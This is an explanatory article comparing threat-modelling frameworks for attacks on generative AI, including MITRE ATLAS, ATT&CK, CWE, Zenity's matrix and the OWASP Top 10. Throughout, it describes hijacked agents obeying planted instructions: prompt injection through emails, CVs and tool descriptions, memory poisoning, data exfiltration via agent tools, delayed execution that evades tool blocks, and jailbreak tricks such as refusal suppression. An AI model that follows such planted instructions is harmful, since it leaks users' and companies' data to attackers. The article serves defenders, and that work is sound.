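# Threat-modelling frameworks for attacks on generative AI: matrices and taxonomies compared

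## How generative AI systems are attacked and what a threat framework records

A generative AI system is a generative model, such as a large language model, together with the software, data, tools and users around it. Threat modelling means working out who might attack such a system, how, to what effect, and what to do about it. A threat-modelling framework provides a shared vocabulary for this by naming attacks, risks or design flaws and setting rules for sorting them. Security teams used such frameworks for ordinary computer networks long before chatbots existed, and several frameworks for generative AI borrow their form.

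### A workplace assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model. An employee asks it to find out what a supplier wrote about the March delivery and reply to the supplier. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, notes saved from earlier conversations, and any emails or documents that seem relevant. The model then produces text, some of which is an answer for the employee and some of which is a call to a tool, such as one that searches the mailbox or sends a message. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

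Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt, so the assistant can answer from company files that were never in the model's training data. The assistant is also an agent, because it chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting tools and data sources to such systems. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes its three roles: a host, which is the assistant application; clients inside the host, each holding one connection; and servers, which offer the tools. When a server connects, it sends a list of its tools with a description of each in ordinary language, and the model chooses a tool based on those descriptions.

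### The attack surface

The assistant's attack surface is every place where an outsider can put something into it or get something out. This includes the training data, so an attack can begin before any employee uses the assistant. The developer trained the model on an enormous body of text, and the company may have trained it further on its own support tickets. Anyone who can slip material into either collection can attempt poisoning without access to the running system. Poisoning means tampering with training data, a model, stored memory or retrieved documents so that later behaviour changes. A poisoned model might work normally for months and misbehave only when a request contains a particular phrase.

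Attackers may want to steal the trained model itself. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. This mainly harms the developer, but the attacker can also use the copy to practise other attacks in private.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker, who may be the user, types it into the prompt. *CWE-1427*, the entry on this flaw in a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives a harmless example. A program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers entered by the user. The user adds to the second number an order to ignore the request and write a pirate poem, and the chatbot complies. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety training or rules forbid, and it works even on a model with no application around it.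 One message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

Retrieved content lets people without an account attack the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him. Any incoming email could carry such an instruction to the workplace assistant. If the assistant saves a note based on a planted email, the attacker has also poisoned its memory, and the instruction can come back in later conversations even after someone has deleted the email.

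The harm depends on which tools the system can use. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests of this on simulated office agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. The testers hid instructions in data that an agent would meet during a legitimate task. They frequently got the agent to download and run an untrusted program, send a user's files in bulk to a stranger, and write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

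Attackers can also exploit the tools a model uses. A tool's description under MCP is free text that the protocol does not check, so whoever controls the server can put instructions there. Shen and colleagues call this tool description poisoning. They also describe an incident from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. When a developer's assistant read one of the files through a repository tool, the text redirected it to a second tool, which took data out of private repositories. Both tools worked as their makers intended, but combining them made the attack possible.

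Finally, attacks can cause harm through a system's outputs. Data leakage occurs when a response contains something the recipient should not have, such as the system prompt, another employee's documents or memorised training text. MITRE illustrates it with a joke-telling agent whose system prompt holds a secret token. When asked to repeat what it knows about its secret, the agent tells a joke and then reveals the token. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, then the more reliable remedy of keeping secrets out of the prompt. Outputs are also dangerous when software executes them. The same entry lists a library that turned questions into database queries and charted the results, where an injected prompt could run arbitrary code in place of the charting code.

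### Why instructions and data share one channel

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's email are all part of that sequence. Developers can put labels around the email, but the labels are also tokens in the sequence. They can also train the model to give the system prompt more weight, but this only changes how likely the model is to follow it.

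David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into a web form. Parameterised queries cure SQL injection because the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. He sees nothing equivalent inside a prompt, and he argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way. He prefers to compare it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a program with high privileges into acting on its behalf. A conventional deputy can be repaired, but he regards a language model as inherently confusable and concludes that designers should limit what it can do.

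MITRE is more optimistic in its catalogue entry, which rates sanitising user-controlled input as highly effective and separating it from system instructions as moderately effective. Sanitising works in MITRE's fix for the pirate-poem program because the program accepts only input with the exact format of a catalogue number, but an email has no such format. David C distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases because an attacker can keep rephrasing a planted instruction. His distrust is the safer assumption for an assistant that reads free text.

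### Why the same attack succeeds once and fails the next time

The same malicious email may hijack an assistant once and fail the next time. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Answers still vary when the "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the result. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is more probable, and the text diverges from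 there.

Attackers can succeed more often by repeating an attack. CAISI tested five malicious tasks that had succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and when it attempted each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 percent. If each task had a 57 percent chance of success on every independent try, at least one success in 25 tries would have been almost certain. The smaller rise therefore suggests that some tasks succeeded often and others hardly ever did. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the effect of repetition does not depend on that model.

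The choice of attack changed the measured success rate even more. On the same model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute devised for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time. A low measured rate can therefore mean that the system is robust or that the test is outdated. MITRE advises running each test case several times and testing again whenever the model changes.

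### Tactics, techniques and procedures

An analyst recording an attack first has to decide how much detail to keep. The usual vocabulary for describing levels of detail comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of how intruders behave in conventional computer systems. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation began ATT&CK in 2013 to document what sophisticated intruders did inside Windows networks, and used it to test whether sensors could detect them. ATT&CK's entries come mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports.

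ATT&CK's main form is an attack matrix, a table with tactics as columns and techniques listed under them. MITRE explains ATT&CK's four levels using the example of password theft from a Windows machine. The last column below illustrates them for the workplace assistant.

| Level | What it records | Conventional intrusion | Workplace assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The adversary's immediate goal | Credential access | Exfiltration |
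| Technique | A way of achieving it | Dumping credentials | Sending data out through the agent's tools |
| Sub-technique | A more specific version | Reading the secrets of the Local Security Authority | Using the mail tool |
| Procedure | The technique as carried out in one case | Using PowerShell to inject code into a system process and scrape its memory | The email with which one attacker got the contract files forwarded |

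A procedure often combines several techniques, and the PowerShell case involves three. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them, because an intruder's goals change along the way.

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 release of Enterprise, the matrix for company networks and cloud services. Separate matrices cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. Older texts count 14 Enterprise tactics; the April release split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its release notes (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

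Shen and colleagues object that ATT&CK describes actions on a system, such as opening files or network connections, and has no good place for an attack that works through the meaning of a text. An analyst would have to file a poisoned tool description under supply chain compromise, although the mechanism is different. Their preprint comes from a company presenting its own taxonomy. It also predates ATT&CK's October release, which added AI-focused techniques to Enterprise and may have narrowed the gap.

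### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses

Two other catalogues often come up in discussions of these frameworks. Both record flaws, whereas ATT&CK records attacker behaviour. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that CVE records leave out risk, impact and fixes because their purpose is to let other databases refer to the same flaw.

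CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the underlying types of flaw. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on CWE defines a weakness as a condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, so one CWE entry can describe the root cause of many CVE records. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, contained 956 weaknesses.

GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The CVE record gives the affected versions, so a customer can move to a later one. The underlying weakness, CWE-1427, can also occur in any other product that builds prompts from outside text. However, MITRE cautions that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and need a different CWE entry.

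### Four questions, four kinds of framework

The company can't learn from either catalogue what to do about its assistant. The frameworks that might help fall into four kinds, grouped by the question each is used to answer.

An attack matrix records what adversaries do, and MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. An analyst investigating the forwarded contract files can break the incident into steps and compare them with steps others have recorded.

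A developer with two weeks before launch needs to know what to fix first, and ranked risk lists are made for this purpose. The best known are the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

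Taxonomies such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute, sort attacks by the attacker's objective. A planted email used to steal files therefore belongs in a different class from one used to stop the assistant from working, even if the injection method is identical.

To find weaknesses in the design, the company starts from a diagram of its own assistant and works through the components and connections using a method such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. This identifies the mail tool that can send to any address as a weakness, whether or not anyone has ever attacked one like it.

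## Attack matrices: recording what adversaries do

ATT&CK gave companies a common way to describe intrusions, and attack matrices for AI are meant to do the same for systems like the workplace assistant. Companies can compare incidents only if they describe them in the same terms. They can then test their own systems against attacks that others have seen, and put defences at the steps that recur across many incidents. MITRE (2026) used its AI matrix, ATLAS, in this way when it looked for the techniques that attackers of the open-source agent OpenClaw rely on.

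Supporters argue mainly from practice. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say that AI security needs the rigour and shared language that transformed conventional security. They call older threat models essential but think these miss attack paths that AI introduces. They are writing about MITRE's own product, but the view has outside support. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat security as a checkbox exercise.

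### From the 2020 matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (ML for machine learning), and MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021. According to its release note for the launch, *June 2021* (2021), MITRE imported 14 of the 16 tactics and several of the techniques from ATT&CK.

MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) announces two new case studies on attacks against predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score things. One covers backdoors in the deep learning models inside mobile apps, and the other covers confusing the neural networks that detect malware. MITRE did not create its entry for prompt injection until October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

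| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes. The last is a count of the entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07. The identifiers run up to T0115, but MITRE has left some numbers unused. ATLAS gained 65 techniques and sub-techniques in the four years to September 2025, and another 66 in the next ten months. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, gives 84 techniques for November 2025, so about half of the latest rise in techniques came within two months.

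Much of the new material came from outside MITRE. In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started the Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for taking part, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. They credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also made it easier to submit entries and moved to monthly releases.

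The count is a poor guide to how many attacks take place, because it depends on how much people contribute and how finely the editors divide the subject. For example, MITRE divides the technique Acquire Infrastructure into six sub-techniques, including one for domain names and another for consumer hardware, but could merge them even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

### Fourteen borrowed columns and two new ones

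The table below lists the tactics of release 2026.07 in their left-to-right order in the matrix. The technique counts exclude sub-techniques.

| Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | 8 | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
| Resource Development | Build, buy or steal what the attack needs | 10 | LLM Prompt Crafting |
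| Initial Access | Get into the AI system | 7 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model itself | 4 | AI Model Inference API Access |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 6 | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | 9 | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 | LLM Jailbreak |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
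| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 | RAG Credential Harvesting |
| Discovery | Learn about the system from inside | 9 | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems | 3 | Use Alternate Authentication Material |
| Collection | Gather material worth stealing | 4 | Data from AI Services |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target model | 6 | Create Proxy AI Model |
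| Command and Control | Send orders to compromised systems | 4 | AI Service API |
| Exfiltration | Get the stolen data out | 6 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Impact | Disrupt, corrupt or destroy | 9 | Cost Harvesting |

The technique column adds up to 111 because eight techniques appear under more than one tactic. AI Agent Tool Invocation appears under three, because an attacker who gets an agent to use its tools may run a command, gain permissions or reach another system.

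Fourteen of the ATLAS tactics include a reference to their counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS.

MITRE made AI Model Access a separate tactic because somebody attacking a model may not have to break into a machine first, as a conventional intruder does. An ordinary customer account may be enough, since every answer reveals something about the model. The tactic has four techniques: querying the model through an API, using a product that contains the model, altering the physical scene that the model's sensors observe, and obtaining the complete model with its parameters.

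AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model. For example, an attacker can refine an attack against an extracted copy of the model before trying it on the real target. MITRE warns that these techniques are hard to counter because some of the work happens offline. The company that runs the workplace assistant would see at most an unusually large number of queries.

MITRE imported all 14 ATT&CK tactics in 2021, but the current file gives later creation dates for four of them: October 2023 for Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, April 2024 for Command and Control, and October 2025 for Lateral Movement. MITRE apparently dropped these tactics and restored each when it had techniques to list under it. In its description of Lateral Movement, MITRE identifies agents as a concern because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

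The two matrices have also begun to diverge. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, but ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion column. A team that tags its alerts with tactics from both now has to decide which of the two new ATT&CK tactics each ATLAS Defense Evasion technique belongs to.

### One entry, field by field

The matrix's entry for prompt injection gives its identifier, AML.T0051, and its name, "LLM Prompt Injection". AML stands for adversarial machine learning and is left over from the matrix's 2020 name.

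MITRE defines the technique as using malicious prompts to make a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. The description also lists attackers' uses for it, such as getting a foothold, bypassing defences or issuing privileged commands, but includes no sample prompt.

The platforms field lists Generative AI and Agentic AI. The maturity field, which grades the evidence behind a technique, is Realized, meaning that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident. Two date fields show when the entry was created (25 October 2023) and last revised (27 May 2026), so an analyst who used the entry in an older report can tell that MITRE has since changed it.

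Some entries have a field for the equivalent ATT&CK technique. The phishing entry, for example, points to T1566, but the prompt injection entry has no such field. The July file predates ATT&CK's October release, which includes AI-focused techniques, so a link may be added later.

The entry for prompt injection lists no references, which is surprising for the best-known attack on language models, especially as the entry for jailbreaks lists 14. Readers who want evidence for prompt injection have to look in the case studies.

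The rest of the information is in a long list of relationships between entries at the end of the file. One relationship assigns prompt injection to the Execution tactic, and others link prompt injection to its three sub-techniques. The first two, Direct and Indirect, follow the usual distinction. In the third, Triggered, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection.

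Triggered has only the Agentic AI label. It fits attacks on an agent that starts work whenever an email arrives, because the sender decides when the attack begins. That email is also content from another source, so the attack could count as Indirect too, and two careful analysts could classify it differently.

MITRE also places prompt injection under Execution, a tactic it defines as running malicious code, but a chatbot that writes a pirate poem on an attacker's orders has run no code. According to the technique's description, prompt injection may also be a way to gain initial access, yet the relationship list doesn't place it in the Initial Access column. That column includes Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which covers getting the malicious text into the victim's email, shared documents or ticketing system.

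ATLAS therefore divides what most people call indirect prompt injection into two events, the attacker delivering the text and a model later following it. The division is awkward at first but useful in an investigation. A malicious email may sit unread in a mailbox for weeks. During that time only the first event has occurred, and the company can still delete the email.

### Platforms, mitigations and case studies

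Each technique has one or more of four platform labels. Enterprise marks methods that work against ordinary company systems, such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts. Predictive AI marks attacks on models that classify or score. Several techniques have only this label, including Craft Adversarial Data, which covers inputs altered so that the model classifies or scores them wrongly. Generative AI marks attacks on text-producing models, and Agentic AI marks attacks on agents.

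The company could filter the matrix to the last two labels to get a shorter list for its assistant. Relying on that list alone would be unwise, because someone with an employee's stolen password can log in and ask the assistant for the contract files. The labels also contain mistakes. In June 2026, MITRE added a sub-technique on stolen web session cookies and labelled it Predictive AI only, although its description covers chat histories and agent control panels. The description also links to a cookie-theft technique as T0103, which is the number for Deploy AI Agent. The matrix's fast growth probably explains such errors, and teams that load the file into their own software should check for them.

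MITRE lists mitigations as separate entries and links each one to the techniques it counters. Each link explains how the general measure applies to that particular attack. For example, mitigation M0036 limits the resources an AI system may consume. Against attackers who push an agent into endless expensive work, MITRE recommends capping its iterations, tool calls, running time and spending. M0035 consists of controlled attacks on one's own system. To test for data leakage, MITRE suggests planting made-up secrets in the data sources and trying to extract them through prompts, retrieval and tools.

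Each case study breaks a particular attack into procedure steps, and since October 2021 each technique's page has drawn examples from those steps. In one case, which MITRE calls LLM Jacking, attackers took over accounts with access to AI services and sold that access. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025, up from 13 when the website launched.

### The GenAI Attacks Matrix

A second matrix, the GenAI Attacks Matrix, appeared in October 2024. A couple of months earlier, Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, had demonstrated attacks on Microsoft Copilot at the Black Hat security conference. Copilot works inside a company's office software, much like the workplace assistant. Security staff who saw the demonstrations accepted the danger and asked what to do about it, but the researchers had no practical answer. Zenity Labs' *TTPs.ai for GenAI-Targeted Attacks*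 presents the matrix as the beginning of one. (TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures.) The project is open source and invites contributions from other companies. It later became the AI Agents Attack Matrix.

The matrix is openly modelled on ATT&CK and ATLAS but has a narrower scope. It covers applications built on generative AI, such as copilots and agents, and leaves out the image classifiers and malware detectors that dominated early ATLAS. It includes three sources of harm: a malicious or curious insider, a malicious outsider, and a confused AI that does the wrong thing without any attacker.

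This matrix also differs from ATT&CK in its evidence. It draws on security research rather than observed adversary behaviour, on the grounds that companies are adopting AI so fast that defenders should prepare before the attacks arrive. It therefore records what adversaries could do, based on what researchers have tried. One of the Copilot attacks has since become a case study in ATLAS.

### What passed from Zenity's matrix into ATLAS

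Zenity's researchers said at the launch that they were working on contributions to other frameworks, and their material reached ATLAS in stages, starting in March 2025. MITRE doesn't label techniques with their contributors, so the file doesn't show exactly which ones came from Zenity. But the entries created that month closely match the subject of Zenity's matrix, and several concern retrieval. In RAG Poisoning, the attacker plants text in the sources that an assistant searches. In False RAG Entry Injection, the attacker hides a fake document inside a real one, formatted so that the model takes it for a separate search result. The attacker may be able to choose the fake document's title, author and date. Monitoring tools miss the fake document, and the company can't delete it directly, because only the model treats it as a separate document.

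A second group followed in October 2025 (September in MITRE's notes on the data). Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques and calls them the first in ATLAS to focus on agents. MITRE lists 15, probably because it includes the Triggered form of prompt injection, which is dated about five weeks later than the others in the current file. In the same release, MITRE renamed the existing technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name is more accurate because an attacker who controls the agent can do harm with a tool without compromising the tool itself.

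Zenity also contributed to the first ATLAS update of 2026. The company argues that traditional threat models assume a human starts the workflow and don't fully account for agents that call tools and run continuously. MITRE had already created several more agent techniques in November 2025, including Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation and AI Agent Clickbait. The latter covers web pages designed to lure an agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code.

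### Context poisoning and exfiltration through tools

AI Agent Context Poisoning is one of the October 2025 group and is in the Persistence column. An agent's context is everything its model reads before choosing the next action. MITRE describes two places in the context where an attacker can leave lasting content.

An assistant's memory is easy to poison because many assistants write to memory during ordinary conversation, for instance when a user asks the assistant to remember how she likes her reports. A planted document can contain the same kind of request, and the assistant saves the attacker's instruction as though it were the user's preference.

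The other is the thread, the history of one conversation. A malicious instruction in a thread lasts as long as the thread does, and longer in systems whose models can read more text at once. Several people may share a thread, so if the company adds its assistant to a group chat, one participant's message can change how the assistant answers everyone else.

Starting a new conversation removes a poisoned thread but leaves poisoned memory in place. Cleaning the memory requires someone to see what the assistant has saved. MITRE recommends testing whether the user can see saved entries and whether those entries expire.

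Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers stealing data through an agent's tools. Any tool that can write outside the conversation can be used this way. The attacker gets the agent to put sensitive data into the tool's inputs, such as the body of an email or a field in a customer record, and to direct the output to a place the attacker can read. MITRE also lists less obvious routes, such as a tool that generates images or videos.

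The entry distinguishes three cases that look identical to the victim. An attacker may use prompt injection to misuse a legitimate tool. The tool may itself be malicious, like a poisoned MCP server that attackers used to steal private user data. Or a poisoned tool may alter the inputs and destination of a legitimate tool that an employee is using for a normal task. In the last case, if the legitimate tool sends email, its log would show an ordinary request followed by an email to the wrong address, and an investigator who examined only that tool would find nothing wrong with it.

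A related technique, LLM Response Rendering, needs no tool. The model's answer includes an image hosted on the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the image's address. The employee's software automatically fetches the image to display it, which sends the data to the attacker. Removing the mail tool would not stop this, so MITRE sensibly lists the two techniques separately.

### Why record behaviour instead of wording

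Zenity's researchers built their matrix partly because of how Microsoft first responded to their attacks. According to Zenity Labs, Microsoft put the demonstrated prompts on a deny list. This helped little, because other prompts that work are easy to find.

Zenity Labs compares malicious instructions to AI agents, which it calls "promptware", with malware. Older antivirus programs recognised known malicious files by their signatures, and attackers learned to alter the files. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products instead monitor how programs behave as they run. Zenity Labs wants defences against promptware to make the same change. It says defenders should assume that some malicious instructions will get through and should learn how an agent behaves during an attack. A record of that behaviour can then guide agent developers and the analysts who look for attacks.

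The argument is convincing about the weakness of deny lists. An attacker can rephrase an instruction, translate it, encode it or hide it in the pixels of an image, and MITRE catalogues such disguises under the technique LLM Prompt Obfuscation. The assistant's tools, by contrast, form a short list that the company wrote. However the attacker words the email, the contract files can leave through the mail tool only if the assistant calls it. CAISI's tests also support the argument, since the best new attack far outperformed the best existing one.

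However, watching behaviour is harder than the comparison with EDR suggests. Much malware does things that legitimate programs seldom do, such as scraping passwords from memory. A hijacked assistant might send an email, which it also does many times a day for good reasons. MITRE notes that exfiltration through tools can pass as a legitimate action. To tell whether an email is malicious, the company needs to know whether the employee asked for it, whether anyone has written to the address before, and what the assistant had just read.

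Attackers can break even that connection with a technique called Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, in which the planted text tells the model to wait for a later event, such as the user's next request. Some agents block certain tools while handling untrusted text, and the delay lets the attack run after the block has ended. The company can learn from a matrix to expect this behaviour, but it still has to recognise it in the logs.

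Zenity, the main author of the matrix, also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It describes itself as a specialist in securing agents, so it gains customers if companies decide that prompt filters are inadequate. David C also makes the case against deny lists, so that case doesn't depend on Zenity's word. The matrix's emphasis on agents calls for more caution, because a company that studies and protects agents will naturally find many attacks on them. The number of agent techniques Zenity contributes doesn't show whether they deserve more of a defender's attention than stolen passwords do.

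### What catalogues of wording are still good for

Other researchers have classified the prompts themselves, and the best-known example is the HackAPrompt ontology of 2023. Sander Schulhoff and colleagues held a public competition in which players tried to make language models ignore their instructions and print a set phrase. They collected more than 600,000 prompts and classified the tricks in them. One class is refusal suppression, in which the player forbids the model to use its usual phrases for declining a request. Another is context overflow, in which the player fills so much of the available space that the model has little room to add anything after the set phrase.

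A HackAPrompt class describes how a prompt manipulates the model, but not who sent the prompt, how it reached the model or what the attacker gained. An analyst could correctly classify the email used to steal the contract files without learning that any files were taken.

ATLAS treats the same material as detail within a technique. Its entry for LLM Jailbreak lists nine common strategies, including role play, fictional framing and gradual escalation over many messages, but MITRE has made none of them a sub-technique. This keeps the matrix stable, since a new trick only requires a change to the entry's text. However, ATLAS has no identifiers for recording which trick an attacker used.

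Testers need that detail because a catalogue of wording helps them vary their prompts. If a team tries 50 prompts that all rely on role play, it learns little about other approaches. For jailbreaks, MITRE recommends testing with several languages, encodings and multi-message approaches, then adding the successful prompts to the guardrails and to the tests that developers repeat after every change. Those tests can show that a known weakness has returned, but not that the system will resist new prompts.

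A catalogue can also help train filters. A filter that catches the common tricks will stop careless attackers and reduce the number of alerts analysts have to read. But the filter becomes a liability if the company trusts it enough to give the assistant more powerful tools.

### The missing priorities

A matrix neither ranks risks nor prescribes controls, as developers complain. ATLAS gives Denial of AI Service and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation a cell each but doesn't show which would do more harm. The number of techniques in a column doesn't show this either. Defense Evasion has 15 and Exfiltration has 6, but most companies would rather face an attacker who hides well and steals nothing than one who hides badly and steals data.

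Visitors to MITRE's ATLAS website can filter techniques by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to set priorities between emerging and established threats. The filter separates attacks that criminals have used from those known only in laboratories, but it does not show how often an attack occurs or how much damage it does, both of which are needed to rank risks.

The mitigations only partly address the other half of the complaint. ATLAS lists mitigations that might help against each technique but doesn't rate how effective they are against it, whereas MITRE's CWE entry on prompt injection does rate its remedies. ATLAS also sets no minimum that every system should meet, so it can't be used to judge whether a company complies.

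Defenders of the matrix can reply that the right ranking of techniques differs between systems. Poisoned memory is a serious threat to an assistant that saves notes but no threat to one that keeps nothing after a conversation ends, so no single ranking would suit both. A company can instead take the matrix, strike out the techniques that need a tool or memory its assistant lacks, and rank the rest by what the company stands to lose.

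An attack matrix suits a bank with a security department, and five of the 16 organisations in the Secure AI project are banks. It works poorly for a developer with two weeks before launch, who would have to read 178 entries before deciding what to fix first.

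## Ranked risk lists: telling developers what to fix first

OWASP publishes ranked lists of ten risks for developers in that position. The original OWASP Top 10 covers web applications, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the list for language models as its counterpart. OWASP's GenAI Security Project maintains the language-model list and added a second list for agents in December 2025.

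One argument for a short list is that most teams have little time. Many companies that build an assistant employ nobody who studies attacks, and a product team can't sort through all the published research. Keren Katz, who co-led the work on the agent list, calls the available information "overwhelming" in a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). A manager can go through a list of ten risks in a single meeting, and a customer can ask several suppliers about the same ten. Ranking the risks also helps a team that runs out of time decide what to leave undone, because hundreds of practitioners are more likely to choose correctly than one team guessing alone.

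Developers seem to want such a guide. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the latest edition in its first 48 hours. The list itself is short, but the full guide is 122 pages, up from 46 in the previous edition, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Citadelo, a company that sells security tests. A developer can read the ten names in a minute and then turn to the pages on the risks that apply.

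### What an entry contains

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* shows how OWASP builds an entry. It first describes Excessive Agency as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when its model produces an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. This applies whatever caused the output, which could be a planted email, a compromised agent elsewhere in the system, or a hallucination by the model.

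Examples come next, under three root causes:

- Excessive functionality: a developer wants the agent to read documents but installs an extension that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool for reading one user's files logs in with an account that can open everybody's.
- Excessive autonomy: the agent deletes documents without asking the user to confirm.

The mitigations mostly remove whatever the agent doesn't need. For example, an agent that has to save its output should get a tool that only writes files, not one that can run any system command. OWASP also recommends that the mail server or database check permissions itself, so that the model never decides whether an action is allowed. It lists logging and rate limits under a separate heading because they reduce the damage but don't prevent it. This grading is cruder than MITRE's effectiveness ratings in CWE, but a developer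 who is short of time can act on it.

The attack scenario closely resembles the workplace assistant. A personal assistant summarises incoming email, and its mail extension can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP offers one remedy for each root cause: an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, and a requirement that the user review and send every message by hand.

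The first two remedies would break the workplace assistant, since it needs to reply to suppliers. The company could adopt the third, or restrict the mail tool to answering the message the employee asked about. OWASP's scenario describes the attack, but the developer still has to work out which remedies would leave the product able to do what it is meant to do.

The entry ends with links to further reading, including an account by the security company PromptArmor of data theft from private Slack channels.

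### The ten risks for language-model applications

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) came out in early August. It keeps all ten categories from 2025, renames one and changes the rank of eight. The descriptions below summarize OWASP's 2025 entries and coverage of the new guide in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and SC Media.

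| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The entry now includes instructions in images, audio and video. |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential data to someone with no right to it. Users often enter the data by accident, and it surfaces in a later conversation. |
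| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | An attacker tampers with or replaces a component from outside, such as a model or a training dataset. |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker manipulates training data, or the later fine-tuning of a model, to plant backdoors or biases. |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Users can make the model do unlimited work. This can stop the service, run up a large bill or let an attacker copy the model. |
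| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model produces something false that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent. |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | Users can extract material meant only for the model. In 2025 the entry was System Prompt Leakage. |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the index that RAG searches let an attacker poison the results or infer what another customer's documents contain. |
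| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it first. |

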